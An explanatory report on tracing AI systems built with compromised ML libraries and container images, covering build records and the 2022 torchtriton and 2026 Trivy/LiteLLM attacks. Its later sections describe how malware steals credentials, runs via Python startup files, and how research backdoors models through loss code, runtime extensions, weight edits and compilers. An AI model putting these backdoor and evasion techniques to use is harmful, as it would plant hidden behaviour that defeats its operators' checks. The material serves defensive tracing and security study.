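# Tracing AI systems built with compromised machine-learning libraries through build records

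## How an AI system is built, and what tracing must answer

A deployed AI system is a trained model together with a lot of ordinary software, including libraries that read the training data, frameworks that do the arithmetic, tools that convert the finished model, and a server that answers requests. Most of this software comes from outside the organisation that runs the system, and much of it downloads automatically whenever someone rebuilds the system. Occasionally a download turns out to have contained malicious code, and its users have to work out where it went. They do this by tracing, which means following the component forward from the build that included it to every system, credential and model it could have affected.

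AI systems borrow a large amount of code. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, assembled a reference stack of 48 open-source projects, with at least one for each job an AI system needs done, and counted the packages they depend on. The 48 projects declare 4,664 packages as direct requirements, and following the requirements of those packages in turn gave 11,508. These dependencies added nearly four lines of code for every line in the projects themselves. Few organisations will run all 48 projects, so the totals overstate what a typical one has to trace, but they also leave out the indirect dependencies of the C and C++ components.

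The discussion from here on uses an invented example, a system called `sorter` that sorts a shop's customer messages by subject. The shop's engineers build it by adapting a freely downloadable language model.

| Step | Takes in | Puts out |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the source | The engineers' edits | Training script, serving code, list of required packages |
| Fetching packages | The list of required packages | Wheels from a package index |
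| Installing | Wheels | Library files in a Python environment |
| Building the training image | A base image, the source, the libraries | A training image |
| Training | The training image, a pretrained model, labelled messages | Saved weights |
| Conversion | The weights, a conversion tool | A smaller model file in a serving format |
| Building the serving image | A second base image, serving libraries and code, the converted model | A serving image |
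| Deployment | The serving image | Running containers that answer requests |

### Packages, versions and pins

Python code is distributed as packages, which the Python Packaging User Guide's *Glossary* defines as versioned archive files that users download and install. A wheel is a ready-built package, and installing one only moves its files into place. A source distribution must first be built on the receiving machine, so its code can run before anyone has used the library. *Secure installs*, from PyPA, the working group that maintains Python's packaging tools, warns that the installer pip by default runs arbitrary code from packages and does not check for remote tampering.

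The packages come from a package index. Python's default is the Python Package Index (PyPI), where any developer can publish. It held 627,810 projects when the study *PyPitfall* (2025) appeared.

`sorter` needs `loader`, a package for reading message files, so `loader` is a direct dependency. `loader` needs a decompression package, `unzipper`, which makes `unzipper` a transitive dependency of `sorter`. *Exploring the SECURITY.md in the Dependency Chain* (2025) defines the depth of such a structure as the longest path from the project to any transitive dependency, which is two steps here. Real chains can be deeper, and *PyPitfall* points out that they often form without the developers' awareness. An engineer at the shop who hears about a problem with `unzipper` and searches the source code for that name will find nothing.

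Each release has a version, such as `unzipper` 1.0.7, and a project can specify which versions it accepts. The requirement `loader>=2.0` accepts version 2.0 and anything newer, so the version a build receives depends on when it runs. The requirement `loader==2.4.1` accepts only that version, which is called pinning. Pinning `loader` alone may still allow the version of `unzipper` to change. PyPA's *Repeatable Installs* addresses this with the command `pip freeze`, which lists the exact version of every installed package, including transitive dependencies.

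A stricter pin adds a digest, a short string that a hash function computes from a file's contents. Changing one byte of the wheel changes the digest, so pip can check the download by comparing its digest with the expected one. Unlike a version number alone, this lets pip detect when someone has tampered with the index or the connection to it and served a different file under the same version.

When requirements are loose, the source code is a poor record of what a build contained, because the same commit built on Monday and again on Thursday can produce two different systems. A digest pin removes that uncertainty. It doesn't protect a team that pinned the malicious release, since that file matches its own digest, but the team can quickly establish what it installed.

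### Images, layers and tags

The engineers put all this in a container image, which bundles an application with the software it depends on, so that they don't have to install everything by hand on every machine. They start from a base image that someone else built, which already contains, for example, an operating system's files and the toolkit for graphics processors. A script called a Dockerfile adds the rest.

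The result is a stack of read-only layers. Docker, whose tools many teams use to build images, describes each layer as the product of one instruction in the script, holding only the changes from the layer below. In the training image of `sorter`, one layer adds the source code and the next adds the installed packages. A later layer cannot erase an earlier one. An example in Docker's *Building best practices* sets a variable in one instruction and unsets it in a later one, but the value remains in the finished image. Files persist in the same way, so an investigator may still find a package in a lower layer after a later instruction uninstalled it.

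People lose track of dependencies in base images. Cesarano and Monperrus observe that an image's real dependencies are everything in all its layers, and that no single file declares them. Training and serving often share a base image, so one update by its publisher changes both environments at once. The shop's engineers could take in a malicious library this way that they never requested, directly or transitively.

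An image's name usually ends in a tag, as in `sorter:1.4`. A tag is a label that can be moved from one image to another. In an example from Docker, the tag `alpine:3.21` might point to version 3.21.1 today and to 3.21.4 three months later. Most publishers move tags on purpose so that users receive fixes when they rebuild, but a tag then leaves no audit trail of the exact images used. An image's digest always identifies the same image. Under the Open Container Initiative (OCI) image specification, an image's manifest points to one configuration and its layers, each by digest, so a change in any layer also changes the image's digest. Teams can pin a base image by digest, just as they pin a wheel, but they then give up automatic security fixes and have to bring in each update themselves, which Docker admits is tedious.

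### The machine that does the building

In most organisations, an automated system called CI/CD builds, tests and releases the software. Each of its jobs runs on a machine called a runner. When an engineer changes a line of `sorter`, a runner copies the repository, fetches the packages, builds the serving image and uploads it to a registry, where other machines can download it.

Many runners are used for only one job. The code-hosting service GitHub provides a new virtual machine for each of its hosted runners, except for a small single-CPU type that runs in a container. According to GitHub's *Supported runners and hardware resources*, that container is removed automatically when the job finishes. Organisations can also host their own runners, which may stay in use for years and accumulate leftovers from thousands of jobs.

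### From training to a running service

The training job starts a container from the training image, loads the pretrained model and the shop's labelled messages, adjusts the model's numbers, called weights, over many steps, and saves them. Cesarano and Monperrus distinguish weights from scripts, which a person can understand by reading, and from container images, which a person can regenerate from source. Weights encode their behaviour in learned numbers, and inspection alone does not reveal it.

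Weights can have a digest like any other file. Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, report that hashing GPT2-XL, a model with about 1.6 billion parameters, takes up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor. That delay is a problem for them because they want to check the model before every use. Tracing needs only one digest, taken when the job saves the file, and half a minute is short compared with the training run.

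The engineers then convert the model by quantizing it, which means storing its numbers at lower precision so that it needs less memory and runs faster. This produces a new file with a new digest, but people tend to keep using the old name, which Cesarano and Monperrus count among the obstacles to tracing. The conversion tool also has its own dependencies, so a malicious library that played no part in training could still tamper with the model at this step.

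The converted model goes into the serving image, though some teams have the server download it at start-up instead. The image then goes to a cluster of machines. Many clusters run Kubernetes, software that starts and supervises containers in units called pods. According to Kubernetes' *Images*, a machine that already has an image under an ordinary tag uses its local copy by default, without checking the registry. If someone has since moved the tag to a different image, the cluster can run old and new code at the same time under one name.

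### The four questions

Suppose now that `unzipper` 1.0.7 was malicious, and that it was on the index for a few hours before anyone noticed. The shop has four things to find out:

1. Which builds took in the malicious artifact?
2. Which running systems came from those builds?
3. Which credentials were within its reach?
4. Which models could it have altered?

"Builds" has to include the training and serving images, test jobs that published nothing, the conversion step, and trial installations of the packages on engineers' laptops.

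Tracing an affected build to running systems requires digests that link the build job to the image it produced, and that image to the pods running it. A matching tag, such as `sorter:1.4`, is weak evidence that a pod is either affected or clean, because the same tag may have pointed to a clean image in the morning and an affected one in the afternoon.

Which credentials malicious code can steal depends on where it ran, and it can steal them even if the build produced nothing. GitHub gives jobs on its Linux and macOS virtual machines administrator rights without a password, and warns that the home directory could contain credentials from an earlier login. Cesarano and Monperrus describe CI/CD systems as holding credentials for package, model and container registries and for production clusters. So a test job that failed halfway may have exposed the key the shop uses to publish its serving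 image. Anyone with that key can publish a malicious `sorter` image that doesn't contain `unzipper`, so a search for `unzipper` won't find it.

The question about models is what the code could have altered, not only what it did alter. A library loaded into the training process can, in principle, change the weights before the job saves them. Anything derived from those weights is then also in doubt, including quantized copies, smaller models trained to imitate the original, and models made by merging it with others. Cesarano and Monperrus define traceability as the ability to list and verify all ancestors and descendants of any artifact, and they find that current experiment trackers, registries and serving software capture this graph only partially. Their precedent is LAION-5B, a public dataset in which researchers found illegal images in 2023. The researchers recommended withdrawing the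 models trained on it where feasible, but nobody could automate this because no software connected the dataset to its descendants.

### Why "is it installed now?" is not enough

The first step is to check every machine for the package. Such a check usually looks for a directory that the installer leaves beside the library's files, named with the package's name and version, such as `unzipper-1.0.7.dist-info`. *Recording installed projects*, in the Python Packaging User Guide, describes this format. The check is quick and worth doing, and finding the package is reason enough to act on that machine. But a match doesn't show when the package arrived, which build installed it or which credentials were on the machine at the time, and failing to find the package rules out very little.

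One reason is that an upgrade removes the old version of a package the same way a complete uninstall does. It deletes every file on the package's own list of installed files, including the contents of the `.dist-info` directory. An engineer who reads the news and promptly upgrades to `unzipper` 1.0.8 is acting sensibly, but the upgrade also removes the simplest evidence that 1.0.7 was ever installed.

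The build machine often no longer exists. The runner that built the serving image on Tuesday was gone by that evening, and only what the job sent elsewhere, such as its log, remains. The finished image may not show which libraries were used either, because Docker recommends building in several stages so that the final image contains only the files needed to run the application. A library used in an earlier stage can therefore have run and read the credentials on the runner without leaving a file in the final image. A thief can use those credentials until someone revokes them, even if the package is removed.

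The check can also miss an affected image that is still running. If someone rebuilds `sorter:1.4` with clean packages and then scans the image now under that tag, the result will be clean, even though pods that started earlier are still running the affected image.

The check fails for weights. A weights file is mostly numbers and does not list the libraries that were present when the training job wrote it. The container that serves the model has different libraries from the one that trained it, so a clean serving container is no evidence about the training run. Cesarano and Monperrus note that a checkpoint's hash authenticates the file but gives no information about the process that produced it. Engineers also cannot check the weights by retraining the model on a clean machine and comparing the results, because even two clean runs of the same procedure give different weights. The training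 job's inputs must therefore be recorded at the time of the run, because nobody can reconstruct them from the model afterwards.

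## How malicious code enters ML libraries and container images

How the hypothetical `unzipper` 1.0.7 reached the package index determines which records will show the compromise. Attackers rarely control every part of the release process. One may hold a key to the package index but have no access to the source code, while another may control the job that builds a release but leave the code in the repository clean. Defenders can often find the attack by comparing the malicious artifact with whatever the attacker didn't change.

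| Route | What the attacker controls | What usually stays genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Name confusion | A package with the same name on another index | The real package, its source and its publisher's accounts |
| Stolen publishing token | The right to upload releases | The source repository and the release jobs |
| Hijacked build pipeline | The job that makes the release | Often the source code |
| Moved image tag | The right to push to an image repository | Earlier images, under their digests |
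| Poisoned base image | An image on which others build | The code and Dockerfile of the images built on it |
| Rebuild while a bad package is live | Nothing that belongs to the image's publisher | Everything in the image except that package |

Attackers have combined these routes. In March 2026, a group known as TeamPCP took over the releases of a security scanner, stole credentials from projects that ran it, and then published malicious versions of an ML library.

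### The right name from the wrong index

PyTorch, one of the main frameworks for training neural networks, publishes nightly packages with its newest code alongside its stable releases. At the end of 2022, the nightly packages for Linux depended on `torchtriton`, which PyTorch kept on its own package index. Someone then published a different package with the same name on PyPI. According to PyTorch, PyPI took precedence over PyTorch's index, so pip installed the PyPI package instead. The PyTorch team learned of this on the afternoon of 30 December and published a warning the next day.

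The warning covered anyone who had installed the nightly version of PyTorch with pip on Linux between 25 and 30 December 2022. Users of the stable version were unaffected because only the nightly packages installed the dependency. The malicious program uploaded files and environment variables from the machine, but it ran only when other code imported `triton`, which PyTorch did not do by default, so some nightly users were probably unaffected too.

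A list of installed packages is poor evidence in a case like this, because the malicious package had the expected name, `torchtriton`. PyTorch's source code contained nothing wrong. The version number helps only if the attacker chose one that PyTorch never used. PyPI's *Incident Report* on the LiteLLM compromise notes that the output of `pip freeze` contains no digests. An investigator needs either the address from which pip downloaded the file or the wheel's digest to compare with the genuine one. The digest that PyTorch published was for the malicious program inside the package, so a team that had kept only wheel digests could not use it to find a match.

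PyTorch renamed the dependency `pytorch-triton` and registered a placeholder on PyPI so that nobody could repeat the trick.

PyPI has required two-factor authentication from everyone who publishes since the beginning of 2024, and that year it added a way for users to report a project as malware. Reports from a pool of trusted reporters can now trigger an automatic quarantine. Projects can also use Trusted Publishers, which gives a known build platform a short-lived token for each release. Attestations then let users check whether a release came through the project's usual workflow. The installers pip and uv now have a "cooldown" setting that makes them ignore releases younger than a chosen age, such as three days.

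None of these measures reserves a name, and an attacker who registers an unclaimed one can also turn on two-factor authentication. A three-day cooldown would have helped only partly in 2022. If the attacker uploaded `torchtriton` on 25 December, the cooldown would have kept it out until the 28th, two days before PyTorch found out. Most of the newer measures are meant to stop attackers from publishing under the name of an existing project.

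### A stolen token: LiteLLM in March 2026

LiteLLM is an open-source library and gateway that applications use to call language models from many providers. On 24 March 2026, an attacker published two malicious versions of it on PyPI. The events that led to this began a month earlier with Trivy, a scanner that checks software for known vulnerabilities. According to Trend Micro, thousands of projects run Trivy in their CI/CD pipelines.

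1. **Late February.** Attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's automation on GitHub and took an access token with broad permissions.
2. **1 March.** Trivy's maintainers disclosed the theft and replaced their credentials, but they missed some. Aqua Security's *Update* (2026), from the company that develops Trivy, acknowledges that the attackers kept access through credentials that still worked.
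3. **19 March.** From about 17:43 UTC the attackers used this access to publish a malicious Trivy release, 0.69.4, and to tamper with two companion tools that run Trivy inside GitHub workflows.
4. **Between 19 and 24 March.** A compromised copy of Trivy ran during a security scan in LiteLLM's CI and read the project's publishing credentials. This is LiteLLM's own understanding, and the evidence for it is incomplete.
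5. **24 March, 10:39 UTC.** The attacker uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI. Version 1.82.8 followed 13 minutes later, by the timeline in SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026), a security firm's analysis.
6. **Later on 24 March.** PyPI quarantined both versions, after about 40 minutes by LiteLLM's account and after 2 hours 32 minutes by PyPI's.

*Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's chief executive and technology chief (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), explains how Trivy, a scanner, could reach publishing credentials it did not need. Every step of LiteLLM's pipeline ran in one shared environment on CircleCI, a commercial CI/CD service. That environment stored the credentials for PyPI and two container registries as permanent values. The pipeline also installed Trivy without pinning its version.

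The evidence is weakest for the theft in step 4. Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* examined the public CI logs and found that LiteLLM's scanning job installed Trivy from Aqua Security's Linux package repository. In every run that Boost Security sampled between 19 and 24 March, the job received version 0.69.3, which was clean. LiteLLM's GitHub workflows did not use the altered companion tool `trivy-action` either. Boost Security could not determine whether the malicious copy came from a direct download or a container image, or ran on a developer's own machine. The scanning job had access to more than 230 secrets, so a single run of the malicious version there would have been enough for the theft.

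The accounts also conflict over how the two releases were published. The evidence favors a direct upload to PyPI. Boost Security found no GitHub release tags for either version, and LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) concludes that the attacker bypassed the release workflow. CloudSEK, a threat-intelligence company, instead writes that LiteLLM's build took in the malicious scanner and then produced and published both releases. SOCRadar suggests that the accounts describe different stages of one attack. That reconciles them on how the attacker got the credential, but a file cannot have come both from LiteLLM's build and from an upload that bypassed it.

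Anyone looking for a direct upload in build records will find no job in the publisher's CI that produced the file and no matching tag in the source repository. The package index has only the file and an upload time. To check its other releases for this gap, LiteLLM downloaded 20 earlier PyPI releases and 20 container images, computed their digests, searched them for known signs of the malware and compared their contents with the corresponding Git commits. All of them matched the commits.

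Comparing a package with its Git repository reveals malicious code only if that code is missing from the repository. The attacker had also taken over Dholakia's GitHub account and used it to close the public warning about the malware 61 minutes after a researcher posted it. Dholakia and Jaff report that no malicious code reached the main branch. If the attacker had added it there before building the packages, the packages would have matched the repository.

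Users of the library had an easier search. No clean release shared a version number with either malicious one, so after the warning, users could identify the malicious versions from a list of installed versions, provided that someone had saved the list at the time. Before the warning, the list would have looked normal. An attestation could have given users an earlier signal, but LiteLLM adopted Trusted Publishers only after the incident. Its PyPI token did not expire, so the thief could wait to use it.

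### Why the official LiteLLM image escaped

Customers who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image were not affected. According to LiteLLM, the build for that image pins its dependencies in a requirements file and does not rely on the PyPI packages the attacker published. Teams that built their own images were exposed if their Dockerfile ran a plain `pip install litellm` while the malicious versions were available. An inventory might list both kinds of image as "litellm", so investigators cannot tell them apart by name alone.

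Teams that never chose LiteLLM could receive it as a transitive dependency. SOCRadar lists MLflow, which tracks ML experiments, and the agent framework CrewAI among the packages that could install it. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the two compromised versions. It estimated from LiteLLM's usual download rate that 40 to 50% of installations were unpinned.

Pinning only partly explains why the official image stayed clean. The stolen environment also held LiteLLM's credentials for publishing container images, and the requirements file would not have stopped an attacker from using them to push a malicious image. GitGuardian (2026) reports that in a separate compromise in October 2026, LiteLLM's release pipeline published a malicious version to PyPI and to container registries.

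### How many organisations were exposed

Estimates of the number of organisations affected appeared in August 2026, when two companies analysed data that the attackers had stolen. Hudson Rock's *Largest AI Supply Chain Breach of 2026* (2026) used a 153-gigabyte archive of 433,909 files and matched 118,829 dumps from CI runners to 2,488 corporate domains. Where the clues conflicted, it gave build-server addresses priority over developers' email addresses. One dump, for instance, contained an email address at the broadcaster SiriusXM, but the servers belonged to its subsidiary AdsWizz. The count omits an unknown number of organisations because many other files contained active passwords but no clue to their owner.

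CloudSEK put the exposure at more than 2,500 companies and 434,000 pipelines, using records from its intelligence sources. It warns that the figures describe reconstructed exposure and do not prove that every listed company was compromised. The number of pipelines is almost exactly Hudson Rock's number of files, and SOCRadar also describes the 434,000 as files. CloudSEK and Hudson Rock probably analysed much the same material, so their agreement confirms little. The pipeline count is also probably too high, because one pipeline can leave a file each time it runs. CloudSEK lists 5,642 runs for a single telecommunications company.

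These totals mostly measure the Trivy stage, although both companies presented the data as the result of the LiteLLM compromise. SOCRadar checked the timestamps in 2,188 organisation records, and 2,085 of them (95%) showed theft before 24 March, before the malicious LiteLLM versions existed. The earliest record dates from 18:05 UTC on 19 March, 22 minutes after the attack on Trivy began. An organisation that appears in the data should search its builds for Trivy first, and finding no trace of LiteLLM does not show that it was unaffected.

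### A hijacked build pipeline

An attacker who controls a publisher's pipeline can use it to build the malicious file, while one who has only stolen a publishing token must build the file elsewhere. Attackers can gain control of a pipeline in several ways. Some workflows start automatically when an outsider proposes a change, and PyPI's guidance warns that attackers have used the title of such a proposal to inject commands. An attacker may also steal an account that has permission to start a release job, or alter a third-party step that the pipeline runs.

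Boost Security found that the attackers' commit behind the malicious Trivy 0.69.4 release changed only workflow configuration files. During the build, a fake version of the step that copies the source code added malicious files, which never entered the repository. Homebrew, a package manager popular on Macs, compiles Trivy from the repository, so its users received a clean program with the same version number.

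Reading Trivy's program code for that release would have revealed nothing wrong. The release carried the project's name and came from its usual build system, and a provenance record could have been accurate on both points. The useful records are the history of the workflow files and a job log with the exact commit of each third-party step. Building the same source independently and comparing the results can also expose code added during the build, but only if clean builds normally produce matching files.

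The attack on Trivy's companion tools is a good reason to record the commit. GitHub workflows usually refer to a third-party step by a version tag, and a Git tag, like an image tag, can be moved. Aqua Security reports that the attackers moved 76 of the 77 version tags of `trivy-action` to malicious commits. Pipelines that used those tags then ran the malicious code without any change to their own files. The real scan still ran after the malicious code, so the job produced its normal output.

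The attackers copied the author, dates and message of each original commit. They could not copy GitHub's signatures, and some of the forged commits were dated 2021 or 2022 although the commit before them dated from March 2026. GitHub's release page still displayed an "Immutable" badge beside the moved tags. Workflows that named the step by its full commit hash were not affected by the moved tags. For workflows that used a tag, a log of the hash it pointed to when the job ran can show whether the job used malicious code.

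### Container images

The attackers also moved tags on Docker Hub, Docker's public registry, where Trivy is available as a container image. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) gives the sequence. At 18:24 UTC on 19 March the attackers pushed a malicious image under the tags `0.69.4` and `latest`, and Aqua Security deleted it at 22:20. At 03:26 on 20 March they pointed `latest` at malicious content again. On 22 March they pushed two more images, tagged `0.69.5` and `0.69.6`, and moved `latest` again. Aqua Security deleted these at 01:26 on 23 March.

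The attackers used Aqua Security's credentials, so these pushes were indistinguishable from ordinary ones at the registry. However, Jeremy (2026) pointed out on a public security mailing list that images 0.69.5 and 0.69.6 had no corresponding release or tag on GitHub. The malicious LiteLLM packages also had no matching release or tag there. Docker notes that a vulnerability scan would not have helped, because the attack involved no known flaw in Trivy's software.

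The digest of the image a machine pulled is usually enough to tell whether a job ran a malicious image. Docker listed the digests of three malicious images, one for each numbered tag, and advised users to look for them in registry mirrors and caches as well as on their own machines. It did not say which digest `latest` pointed to after the tag moved on 20 March. Any pull of `latest` between 18:24 UTC on 19 March and 01:36 UTC on 23 March, the period Docker gives, is therefore suspect even if its digest is not among the three.

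Teams run Trivy's image on its own. The same theft from the publisher of a popular base image would spread further, because every image built on that base during that time would inherit the malicious layers. If the base image shared by `sorter`'s training and serving images were malicious, both finished images would have new digests that no warning would list, and the shop's source code and Dockerfiles would be unchanged. But inherited layers normally keep their own digests, so the shop could compare the layers listed in its image manifests with those of the malicious base. A build record that includes the base image's digest makes this search quicker.

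An image can also become malicious without an attack on its publisher or base image. If the shop had rebuilt `sorter` on 24 March with an unpinned requirement that brought in LiteLLM, its own pipeline could have put the malware into an image, pushed it with the right credentials and signed it, and a signature check would succeed. A component list made from the finished image would show LiteLLM 1.82.7 or 1.82.8 if the package was still there. The installer's output in the build log would show it even if a later build stage had left it out.

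The time of a build doesn't reliably show whether it included the malware, because build tools save finished layers and reuse them. A build that ran while the malicious versions were on PyPI may have reused a layer from the day before and never contacted the index. A build a week later, after PyPI had removed the malware, may still have included it by reusing a layer from 24 March. The later build's log may contain no download, so the investigator has to find the earlier job that created the layer.

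## What a compromised library does to hosts and to models

Malicious code in a library can harm the machine that runs it, usually by stealing credentials, or it can harm a model by changing its weights or its answers. If the code harmed machines, the shop that runs `sorter` needs to find every place where it ran and work out what it could reach from there. If it harmed a model, the shop also needs to know which step used the library, because a change made during training stays in the weights, while a change made during serving may leave no trace in them. The attacks on Trivy and LiteLLM and the false `torchtriton` package all harmed machines. Almost all the evidence of harm to models comes from experiments.

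### Theft and remote control

The security firm HiddenLayer published its analysis, *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026), on the day of the March attack. The malware collected environment variables, login keys, cloud credentials, Kubernetes secrets, cryptocurrency wallets and shell history, encrypted them, and sent them to a domain that imitated LiteLLM's own. It also installed a separate program as a background service that repeatedly contacted another server for more code to run. On a Kubernetes cluster, it tried to start privileged pods and install the same program on every machine.

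A cluster machine could therefore carry the attacker's program even if no affected image had run on it. If the shop traces LiteLLM from builds to images to pods, it will find where the malware started but may miss the machines it spread to.

Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the malicious LiteLLM release of 21 October 2026, version 1.107.0, also targeted saved browser logins and the authentication files of AI coding tools such as Codex and Claude. On machines that ran LiteLLM as a gateway, it tried to read the credentials and model settings in the gateway's database. TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* (2026) describes a separate loader that checked a reference on GitHub every hour, then downloaded Python code from an outside server and ran it.

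An analyst can study the malicious package to list what its own code steals, but not to determine what code the loader downloaded, because the attacker could have sent different code to different machines or changed it from hour to hour. If the loader ran on a training machine, the downloaded code could have altered weights there, although no published account of the attack reports this.

Some attackers mainly want computing power, and machines with graphics cards are attractive for mining cryptocurrency. Mining software slows other jobs and raises the operator's bill until someone stops it. But it can usually read the same files as software that steals credentials, so the operator should still check which credentials were on the machine.

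Credential theft can also lead to later attacks elsewhere. Infosecurity Magazine's *TeamPCP Expands Supply Chain Campaign With LiteLLM PyPI Compromise* (2026) quotes Brett Leatherman, an assistant director at the FBI, who expected follow-on intrusions and extortion attempts in the weeks after the March attack.

### Code that runs whenever Python starts

Most library code, like the `torchtriton` malware, runs only when a program imports it. An installed Python package can also run code without being imported.

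When Python starts, the standard `site` module processes every `.pth` file in the directory that holds the installed packages, as HackerNoon's *I Spent 48 Hours Responding to the LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) explains. These files normally add directories to the list that Python searches for libraries, but Python also executes any line in them that begins with `import`. Python then tries to import a `sitecustomize` module, which administrators can use for local settings. A package that puts either kind of file in the right directory can run its code before the application's first line runs.

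In LiteLLM 1.82.7, released in March, the malware ran when a program imported LiteLLM's proxy module. Version 1.82.8, also released in March, added a startup file, `litellm_init.pth`, so the malware could run without an import. By HiddenLayer's count, 1.82.8 made up roughly 86% of the downloads of the two versions. The October release had both a `.pth` file and a `sitecustomize.py`.

Suppose `unzipper` 1.0.7 contained a startup file. Searching `sorter`'s source code for programs that import `unzipper` would not show who was exposed, because the malware would run whenever Python started in the same environment, even for a test runner, a code formatter or a notebook. It would also run in every pod that started Python from the affected serving image, and each pod would expose its own credentials. One affected build can therefore cause many exposures, and the shop has to list the credentials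 for each.

Accounts differ on which Python processes a malicious startup file affects. A HackerNoon article says the malware ran in every Python process on the machine, while Help Net Security limits this to the affected environment. The narrower description fits how Python normally works. An engineer may keep several environments on one laptop, each with its own package directory, and Python reads the startup files of the environment it is starting in. The clean environments offer little protection, though, because malware running in the affected one can read the same user's files elsewhere on the laptop.

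A runner that installed 1.82.8 and never started Python in that environment again probably kept its secrets. The pip process that installs the wheel is already running when the new startup file arrives, so the file takes effect only the next time Python starts. Few teams could prove that Python never started again, since many build commands start it without mentioning it in the log. HiddenLayer advises assuming that every credential on a system that installed either version was stolen, even though 1.82.7 needed an import to trigger the theft.

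Startup files also complicate the search. The obvious check, `pip show litellm`, starts Python, which runs the malware again. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* reports that affected users should therefore not run pip first. An investigator can instead use the shell to list the package directory and look for the startup files or `litellm-1.107.0.dist-info`. LiteLLM warns that the machine may be compromised even if none of these are found.

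### Changing a model during training

At each step of training, the model makes predictions, and the code computes the loss, a number that measures their error. The code then calculates the gradient, which gives the direction to change each weight to reduce the loss, and a component called the optimizer makes the change. Malicious code that controls the loss can control what the model learns.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, tested this with an attacker who could change only the code that computes the loss. The attacker never saw the training data, the training run or the finished model, which is roughly the position of someone who publishes a malicious library and waits. During training, the code made altered copies of ordinary examples, added a trigger to them, and gave them the label the attacker wanted. It then replaced the normal loss with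 a combination:

loss = α₀ × (loss on the real task) + α₁ × (loss on the backdoor task)

The multipliers α₀ and α₁ set how much each task counts. Because the attacker can't know in advance which values will work, the code calculates them during the run from the gradients of the two tasks. The original optimizer then updates the weights as usual.

| Real task | Trigger | Accuracy on the real task, without and with the backdoor | Accuracy on the backdoor task, without and with the backdoor |
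|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects, trained from scratch | Nine-pixel pattern | 65.3%, 65.3% | 0%, 99% |
| Recognising objects, from a pretrained model | One pixel | 69.1%, 68.9% | 0%, 99% |
| Judging film reviews | A director's name | 91.4%, 91.3% | 53%, 98% |
| Counting faces | One pixel | 87.3%, 86.9% | 4%, 62% |

The film-review model is the closest to `sorter`. It labelled reviews as positive when they mentioned Ed Wood, a director famous for bad films, and nobody had to tamper with the reviews. A similar backdoor in `sorter` could send every message that mentions a certain company to the wrong department. The face-counting model learned a different task, identifying four particular people, but did it much less reliably.

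An ordinary accuracy test would not reveal any of these backdoors. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also found that the automated tests in three popular PyTorch projects checked the shape of the loss but never its value. The attack uses extra time and memory, which a team with stable measurements from earlier runs might notice, but the attacker can reduce this overhead by altering only a tenth of the batches. Reading the source code could reveal the change, unless the malicious code was added only during the release.

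Later work moves the attack deeper into the software. ONNX Runtime, an engine for training and running models, accepts extensions that speed it up on particular hardware. *(A)iSpy* (Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) presents a malicious extension that can read and change gradients and weights just before the optimizer uses them. In the paper's main attack, an accomplice outside the company puts an image with a faint hidden mark into the training data. The extension detects the mark and makes that image count far more than the others.

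A single marked image raised the backdoor's success rate from 0.3% to 97.2% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, and from 0.1% to 92.9% on the much larger ImageNet. The paper's introduction reports more than 97% on all three datasets, but its results support that only for CIFAR-10. Two filters for poisoned training data caught at least 96% of the bad CIFAR-10 images when these made up 2.5% of the set, but missed the bad image when there was only one.

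Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's code makes its own poisoned examples, so an audit of the training data would not find them. The extension in *(A)iSpy* also depends on the training data, so an investigator should find out where the training examples came from as well as which libraries were present. The *(A)iSpy* backdoor experiments used only image classifiers, so the film-review experiment is better evidence about a text model such as `sorter`.

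The same extension can do damage without a backdoor or an outside partner. One version adds noise late in training to make the finished model one to three percentage points less accurate, a loss the team would probably blame on its training settings. Another version, which does need a partner, hides those settings in the weights, and Rahaman and colleagues recovered them without error in all 57 runs. If the team published such a model, it would leak the settings without the training machine making a suspicious network connection.

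A malicious package can compromise a model even if the package has nothing to do with machine learning. Rahaman and colleagues cite Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2025), who showed that a compromised Python dependency can access the memory it shares with an ML program, plant a backdoor and steal weights. If the training process loads `unzipper`, the shop therefore cannot clear the model just because `unzipper` only decompresses files.

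### Editing weights after training

Malware that can write to a model's stored weights can add a backdoor without taking part in training. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports adding one to Phi-2, a small Microsoft language model, in 332 seconds by changing about 0.0002% of its parameters. The trigger made the model produce a short target text exactly. On eight ordinary prompts, the model's top choice for the next word stayed the same at every position checked, but eight prompts are too few to show that the rest of its behaviour was unchanged.

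In *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (2026), OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra directly edited the weights of small image classifiers. The edited models gave the attacker's answer on every test image that contained the trigger, with no measured loss of accuracy on ordinary images. The edits required neither training data nor running the target model. In one setup, changing six weights was enough, though this may not hold for other triggers or starting models.

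Comparing a model file with a digest taken when the training job saved it can reveal later edits, but not tampering inside the training process. If an affected machine could write to the model store but did no training, this comparison may be enough to determine whether the machine was used to alter stored models.

### Changing a model during conversion

A model compiler turns trained weights into a program that runs efficiently on a particular chip. In *ImpNet*, Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) modified TVM, a widely used compiler, to add a small trigger detector to the compiled program. When the detector finds the trigger, the program gives the attacker's output instead of the model's. The backdoor worked every time in their tests and did not affect accuracy on clean inputs.

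One trigger was a pattern in the spacing of the word "and". It had seven gaps of up to nine tokens (words or pieces of words) each, so there were 9⁷, or about 4.8 million, possible patterns. The researchers searched Wikipedia for their chosen pattern and found no match. Ordinary test messages are therefore very unlikely to set off such a backdoor, but an attacker can write a natural-looking message that does.

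ImpNet does not change the weights, so checks on the training data, the training process or the original weights file do not detect it. When a tool converted a compiled language model's machine code back into readable form, the detector added about 600 lines to a function of 12,000. Clifford and colleagues thought that finding it would generally be impractical without knowing the exact attack. They also point out that a signature on the model does not help if the signer used a malicious compiler.

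If the shop kept the original weights, it can repair this kind of damage by converting them again with a clean tool. It must also know that the malicious tool could not write to those weights, because a compiler can insert a backdoor into them too.

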